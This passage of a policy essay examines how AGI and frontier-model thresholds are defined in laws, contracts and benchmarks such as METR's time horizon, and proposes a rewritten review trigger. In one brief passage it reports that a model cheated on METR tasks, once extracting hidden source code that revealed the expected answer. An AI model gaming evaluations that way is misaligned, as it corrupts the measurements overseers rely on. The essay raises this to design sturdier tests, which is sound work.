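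An international agreement could have the same problem. Suppose China and the United States promised to notify each other before training "AGI", and the Chinese text used the standard translation. Chinese officials could reasonably read the promise as covering ordinary chatbots, while American officials read it as covering only systems that outperform humans. Each side might then accuse the other of breaking the agreement, even though both were following it as they understood it. The negotiators could avoid this by describing the systems in both languages instead of using the term.

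### Should regulators be able to move the line?

Since thresholds drift, lawmakers have to decide who may update them. They have given very different answers:

| Text | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | the Commission, unless the European Parliament or EU governments object | up or down |
| SB 53 | the legislature, after yearly advice from the Department of Technology | up or down |
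| AI Risk Evaluation Act | the Energy Secretary proposes, Congress approves | up or down |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | an Under Secretary of Commerce | up only |

The main argument for letting regulators decide is speed. At a threefold annual gain in efficiency, a threshold is out of date by a factor of nine after two years, and legislatures often take longer than that to amend a law. Policy Gradients praises the FRONTIER Act for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute, so that assessors can adapt as capabilities change. The American Enterprise Institute's report likewise argues that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

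Lawmakers can easily address one possible argument for fixed definitions, that developers need to know the rules before they spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run. Under the July FRONTIER Act, a new threshold couldn't take effect until at least 180 days after publication and wouldn't apply to earlier obligations.

Accountability is harder to fix, because an official who can redefine "frontier model" can extend the agency's power or exempt a favored company without a vote by elected representatives. California's legislators considered giving their attorney general this kind of power but took it out of the bill. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists the removal among changes made to address opponents' concerns, along with an increase in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The legislature kept control, but it now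 has to act every time a threshold needs changing. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and other governments may copy what California does with them. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out the law will affect AI governance around the world.

The FRONTIER Act's compromise seems the least suited to the problem. It directs the Under Secretary to set the threshold so that it covers the models that present catastrophic risk, taking better algorithms into account. But better algorithms let developers build a dangerous model with fewer operations, and the Under Secretary can only raise the threshold. If a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could help someone make a biological weapon, the Under Secretary would have no power to cover it. The rule against lowering the threshold has a reasonable aim,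 which is to protect small developers from gradually expanding regulation, but it conflicts with the instruction to cover models that present catastrophic risk.

A legislature could avoid much of this discretion by writing a schedule into the law, for example a threshold that halves every year. Developers could then plan years ahead, but the schedule would set the wrong threshold if efficiency improved much faster or slower than expected. The EU's power to designate individual models guards better against that error. The Commission could have designated a model like DeepSeek-V3 without changing the threshold for everyone else. But it would have had to show that the model's capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models, and the operation count was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

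## Which definitions keep their meaning over time

A definition with a fixed meaning may stop tracking what matters. The threshold of 10²⁶ training operations in American AI laws means the same thing it did in 2023, but models trained with that much computation are now much more capable because algorithms keep improving. "Transformative AI" still describes the change people care about, but readers with the same evidence can disagree about whether it has happened.

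The two aims can conflict. Statisticians who measure inflation could price the same basket of goods forever and get comparable figures, but a basket from 1970 would leave out mobile phones. They therefore update the basket from time to time, price the old and new baskets side by side for a while, and join the two series. A test for general AI needs to be updated in a similar way.

### Five tests

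These five tests cover most of the failures in the surveys, contracts, policies and laws above:

1. **A comparison group fixed to a year.** If a definition compares AI with people, it should specify which people and when, so that better tools for those people can't raise the bar.
2. **A fixed and published set of tasks.** Nobody should be able to choose the tasks after seeing what a system can do.
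3. **A decider without a stake.** Whoever declares the definition met should gain nothing from the answer.
4. **Resistance to false results.** A system shouldn't pass without the ability, or fail despite having it, as could easily happen with Metaculus's Atari game.
5. **An early signal.** The result should arrive while people can still act on it.

Keeping tasks fixed makes false results more likely, because developers can train on tasks they have seen. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems get nearly everything right. A sensible compromise is to publish the rules for choosing tasks, along with some examples, and let an independent body keep the remaining tasks secret.

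An independent decision-maker also needs evidence it can show to others. METR could share its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions mean outsiders have to trust METR's judgment.

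The same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold of doubled progress. Cotra (2026) read METR's assessment and wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that she thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. She works at METR but had not seen the redacted material. METR estimated a doubling, but according to Lifland and colleagues it wouldn't have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range is so wide around the threshold of 2, whoever decides whether Anthropic has met it has a lot of discretion.

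### How the tests compare with Aguilera Briones's criteria

In his June 2026 paper, Aguilera Briones scores definitions of AGI as low, partial or high on five criteria. Operationalizability means competent people could agree on the result of a test. Generality means the definition requires breadth across areas chosen in advance. The other three are a clear position on autonomy, a specified reference standard, and procedural stability, which means the same rule gives comparable results over time. In a separate, unscored governance audit, he records who wrote each definition, who profits from it and who certifies it.

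| Test | Nearest part of his framework | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group fixed to a year | reference standard | he requires a specific group but not a year |
| Fixed and published tasks | operationalizability, generality, procedural stability | he also requires breadth |
| Decider without a stake | governance audit | he describes this but doesn't score it |
| Resistance to false results | generality, in part | a broad test can still be gamed |
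| Early signal | none | |

None of the five tests corresponds to his autonomy criterion, but any trigger should include that criterion because a system may do well only when a person guides it.

The frameworks differ partly because they have different purposes. Aguilera Briones wants definitions that can settle a public claim that AGI has arrived. He notes that someone who wanted to trigger protective action early would accept more false alarms and weigh the criteria differently. Early warning matters much more for a safety policy than for a historian's judgment.

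He gave the OpenAI charter's definition a partial score on all five criteria. The psychometric definition, based on a battery of human cognitive tests, scored high on operationalizability, generality and reference standard, and partial on the other two. He chose the definitions, scored them and ran the demonstration alone, and he says independent raters still need to try the method. The marks in the table below are the same kind of judgment, and another reader could reasonably score several of them one step higher or lower.

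### Training compute

Training compute avoids two of the problems because measuring it involves no tasks or comparisons with humans. It also gives a very early signal, since developers plan their training runs in advance. Developers count the compute themselves, but counting leaves them less discretion than judging ability would.

A compute threshold is prone to both false negatives and false positives. A capable model trained efficiently can stay below it, as DeepSeek-V3 did, and a large failed experiment can cross it without producing a model that can do much. The threshold is therefore useful for deciding which models to test, but it is a poor substitute for testing them.

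### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the most widely followed attempt to measure general progress on one scale. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to do most of them. It averages the times of the successful attempts.
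3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time people needed.

If a task takes people time t, the curve has the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ]

where h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With b = 1 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the 80% horizon is 3 hours and the 99% horizon is about 7 minutes. A trigger that mentions a time horizon without a success rate is therefore almost meaningless.

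METR's time horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an agent can work. It is based on people who are new to the project, such as freelancers or new hires. METR warns that an 8-hour horizon wouldn't mean AI could automate all jobs, because most work is messier than METR's test tasks and depends on other people.

METR has revised the measure several times without changing its name. In January, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and changed 53 of the existing ones. Estimates for individual models changed by between −57% and +55%, although most stayed within the old margins of error. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thought the new tasks were better and accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modeling mistake had cut recent models'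 50% horizons by up to 20%.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, found that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. When it allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for failed human attempts, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That uncertainty is tolerable for extrapolating the trend, but not for deciding whether a model has passed a legal threshold of 8 hours.

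Equal steps on the scale also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed all 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains.

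The biggest problem is that METR is running out of hard tasks. It had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of 8 hours or more, and estimated the rest. METR (2026) called even the enlarged set "nearly saturated" in the same month that it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Understanding AI reported that METR researcher David Rein wrote, "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". Since May, METR has warned that figures above 16 hours are unreliable.

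The 80% horizon is shorter, so it has stayed measurable for longer. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR estimated the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Forecasters can learn this quickly that they were too cautious only when the question has a numerical answer.

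Newer models have been harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities. The same month, METR (2026) found that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

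In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that need judgment. For example, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also describes these capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure".

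Longer tasks are expensive to time. If horizons doubled every 131 days, they would grow from 16 hours to a full working month of 167 hours in about 15 months. To time 30 month-long tasks with three people each, METR would have to pay for about 15,000 hours of skilled work, or more than seven working years. An AI company or a government could afford that, but METR would have to start well before it needed the results.

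Even a perfectly measured horizon might be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of that gap comes from the extrapolation, since METR hadn't measured these models. Some of the tasks people give to agents may also be impossible or badly described, which would sharply lower the 80% horizon even for an excellent system. Still, the gap is too large to ignore, and it is in the direction METR's warnings suggest.

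A fairly independent party therefore judges the time horizon, and the measure gives an early signal. It only partly meets the other criteria, because METR adds tasks and people over time and success on clean tasks can overstate ability at real work.

### Psychometric scores and LEAP's definition

The ten broad abilities behind a psychometric score are stable because psychologists chose them without any AI company's product in mind. A developer can't drop memory from the list just because its model has none. The test items and their weights are less stable, and no permanent body is responsible for giving the test. The human standard can also change. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, and publishers recalibrated their tests, so a definition that uses a "well-educated adult" as its standard needs to specify the year.

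Aguilera Briones raises the deeper problem that a test may not measure the same thing in people and machines. Repeating a list of digits tests a person's working memory, but a model may still have the list in its input. A low score can also mislead, since a system without long-term memory might still do most office work by keeping good notes.

Of the candidates, LEAP's definition best fixes the comparison, because it specifies a percentile, a year and a cost limit. A panel votes on whether a system meets the definition, so no single company decides, although the panel includes people from the AI industry. The vote could be wrong if members are slow to accept what a system can do, and the list of occupations may change.

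LEAP's main weakness as a trigger is that it comes late. A system has to beat strong professionals in *every* non-physical occupation, so a single occupation where it falls short could delay the result for years after AI had changed all the others. That standard is reasonable for a question about when AGI will exist, but a government that waited for this vote would probably start preparing too late.

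### The Automated Coder

The Automated Coder milestone, reached when AI alone could match a present-day project's human coders, gives a very early warning because it concerns the work that speeds up AI itself. The definition also ties the comparison to a particular time and doesn't let the human coders use AI tools. But no company will run this comparison, because it would have to make all its engineers work without AI for a year. Forecasters have to infer the result from time horizons or from staff estimates of how much AI helps them.

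Those estimates are shaky. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff informally put their uplift at about 12 times, compared with an earlier average of 4. In Kokotajlo's simple formula, with his other numbers unchanged, an uplift of 12 puts the Automated Coder about four months away, instead of the 21 months he got in August.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a promising alternative. METR randomly assigned people to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and everyone spent eight hours making the same training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. If METR kept the task and compared each new model with the last, it could multiply the speedups to track progress without relying on self-reported productivity. This was a pilot with a single task, and METR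 would also need a group with no AI to measure total uplift.

### Jobs and growth

Someone who cares about AI's effect on work could measure it directly, for instance as the share of 2025's working hours spent on tasks that AI now does. The baseline year stays fixed, and a statistical agency doing the measuring would have little reason to favor one answer. The agency would have to keep a list of 2025's tasks, because its usual categories change as new occupations appear.

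Employment figures alone would be misleading. If AI takes over half the work of ten accountants, but the price of accounting halves and clients buy twice as much, all ten keep their jobs. Professional rules can also keep people in jobs that AI could do. In a recession, jobs disappear for reasons unrelated to AI. An agency would have to observe the work itself to avoid these errors.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) does something like this on a small scale. Hong tried six models on real tasks from her employer, the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two with the top scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. One employer's work doesn't represent the whole economy, but repeating such trials in many workplaces would give results years before the employment statistics did.

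Definitions based on economic growth are even further removed from the technology. They need no comparison group or list of tasks, and growth matters directly to people's lives. But growth can rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in 2021, when world output grew by about 6%, mainly because it had shrunk in the pandemic the year before. And if AI caused a disaster, growth would fall even though the technology had transformed the world.

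Growth is also the last signal to appear. Economists would want perhaps three years of data to tell a lasting acceleration from a good year. At the 30% annual growth in Davidson's report, the economy would more than double in that time.

### The results

| Candidate | Fixed comparison year | Fixed tasks | Decider without a stake | Resists false results | Early signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | not needed | not needed | partly | no | yes |
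| METR's time horizon | partly | partly | yes | partly | yes |
| Psychometric score | partly | partly | partly | partly | yes |
| LEAP's AGI | yes | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Automated Coder | yes | partly | no | partly | yes |
| Automation of jobs | yes | partly | yes | partly | no |
| Economic growth | not needed | not needed | yes | partly | no |

No candidate passes all five tests, and none fully resists false results. Early signals come from test results or inputs, which may not carry over to real-world use, while the measures closest to real-world use become available late. This seems to be a trade-off that better wording can reduce but not remove. Sarma and colleagues similarly conclude that several imperfect signals together are worth more than any single definitive measure.

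Some pairs work well because their errors have different causes:

- **Training compute and a capability test.** The operation count shows in advance which models to test, and the test shows what they can do. Regulators would still need a way to test an efficient model below the line.
- **The time horizon and the automation of jobs.** The horizon gives warning, and workplace data show whether it means anything. A widening gap between them, like the one Naam describes, would be a reason to look for what the tasks leave out.
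- **A psychometric score and LEAP's definition.** The score shows which abilities are missing, and the occupational standard shows whether those gaps matter at work.
- **The Automated Coder and a fixed research task.** Outsiders could use the task to check what a company says about its own speedup.

A policy's error rates depend on how it combines measures. Suppose two measures each have a 10% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real case, and their errors are independent. If either measure is enough to act, the chance of a false alarm is 19% and the chance of a miss is 4%. If both are needed, false alarms fall to 1% but misses rise to 36%. Real errors overlap, so the actual gains would be smaller. Either measure should be enough to trigger a minor precaution such as a review, while a drastic one such as halting development might require both.

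### Rewriting a trigger

The clause "when AGI is reached, an independent review is required" does not define AGI or specify who declares it or whether a system inside a laboratory counts. The version below is one way to rewrite it, and the parties could change its numbers before signing.

| Element | New wording |
|---|---|
| Stage | The clause covers any AI system the developer has trained, released or not, with the tools its own staff use. |
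| Tasks | The system attempts 400 tasks, 100 from each of four groups of non-physical occupations. Each takes a professional between an hour and a week. The system works alone once it has its instructions. |
| Comparison year | In 2027, three experienced professionals do each task without AI. The testing body keeps their work. |
| Success rate | Assessors who don't know who did the work rate the system's result at least as good as the median professional's on 50% of all tasks and on 40% in each group. |
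| Cost | The system costs no more than five times the professionals' pay for the same tasks in 2027, adjusted for inflation. |
| Decider | An independent testing body with a fixed fee tests the developer's best system every six months, and whenever the regulator asks. If the developer refuses access, the trigger is met. |
| Review date | The body reviews the tasks every January, and as soon as any system succeeds on 80% of them. |
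| Replacement | The body runs the old and new tests on the same systems and sets the new pass marks to match the old ones. A new test never changes an earlier verdict. |

Once the trigger is met, the independent review has to start within 30 days.

A 50% success rate is less demanding than it sounds. About half of experienced professionals would do better than the median of three colleagues, so a system that scores 50% is roughly as good as a typical professional. That rate is suitable for triggering a review, which costs little and should come early. A clause that let AI run a power station without supervision would need a far higher rate.

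The comparison year is 2027 because a past year can be used only if somebody kept samples of the work done then. If an average task takes a day, recording the work would take about 9,600 hours, or roughly five working years. The recording also has to happen soon, because professionals who are used to working without AI will get harder to find.

The replacement rule deals with the kind of change METR made in January. Suppose a contract had set a trigger at a 50% time horizon of three hours. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the old tasks and 214 minutes on the new ones, so it would have missed the trigger before the change and met it afterward. The trigger can be converted because METR ran several models on both sets. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 289 minutes to 320. Three hours on the old tasks falls between the two models' horizons and corresponds to about four hours on the new tasks. With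 the trigger at four hours, GPT-5 still misses it and Opus 4.5 still meets it.

This works only if there are systems on both sides of the line when the test changes and the old test still separates them. The body therefore has to start work on a replacement when a system reaches 80%, before the tasks run out. Aguilera Briones gives ARC Prize as an example of what happens otherwise. It replaced its first reasoning test openly and for good reasons, but scores on the second version can't be compared directly with scores on the first.

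### A borderline system

Nobody has run these 400 tasks, so it isn't known whether any current model would meet the trigger. The best ones are probably uneven. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Hong's trial suggests that even the later GPT-6.2 Astra would struggle with some kinds of research work. Here are invented scores for a system with an even more uneven profile, tested twice:

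| Occupations | First test | Six months later |
|---|---|---|
| Software, engineering and science | 80% | 82% |
| Finance and business | 60% | 62% |
| Law and administration | 40% | 46% |
| Teaching and media | 30% | 44% |
| All tasks | 52.5% | 58.5% |

Under the old clause, the developer's president could have announced AGI after the first test, since the system already did more than half the tasks as well as a typical professional. A critic could have disputed this by pointing to the system's performance at teaching. The new clause isn't triggered at the first test, because 30% is below the 40% required in each group. It is triggered at the second, and the review begins without either side having to change its mind about what AGI is.

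Chance still matters near the line. With 100 tasks in a group, a system whose true success rate is 44% would score below 40% almost a fifth of the time. The body could retest any group that scores within five points of the line, using fresh tasks, and combine the results. The occasional remaining mistake would usually make the review six months early or late, which is much less serious than a dispute over whether to hold it at all. But if AI keeps improving at the recent rate measured by METR, time horizons will grow about 2.6-fold in six months, so the regulator should ask for an extra test whenever a developer starts using a much stronger model internally.

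The rewrite also gives a company that hopes to avoid the review a reason to make its system do badly in the test, for example by providing poor tools or too little time. The wording on stage helps, because the body has to test the system with the tools that the company's own staff use. The body could also compare the results with what the company tells its customers. If a model fails at bookkeeping in the test while the company sells it to accountants, the body should repeat the test with the setup those customers get.
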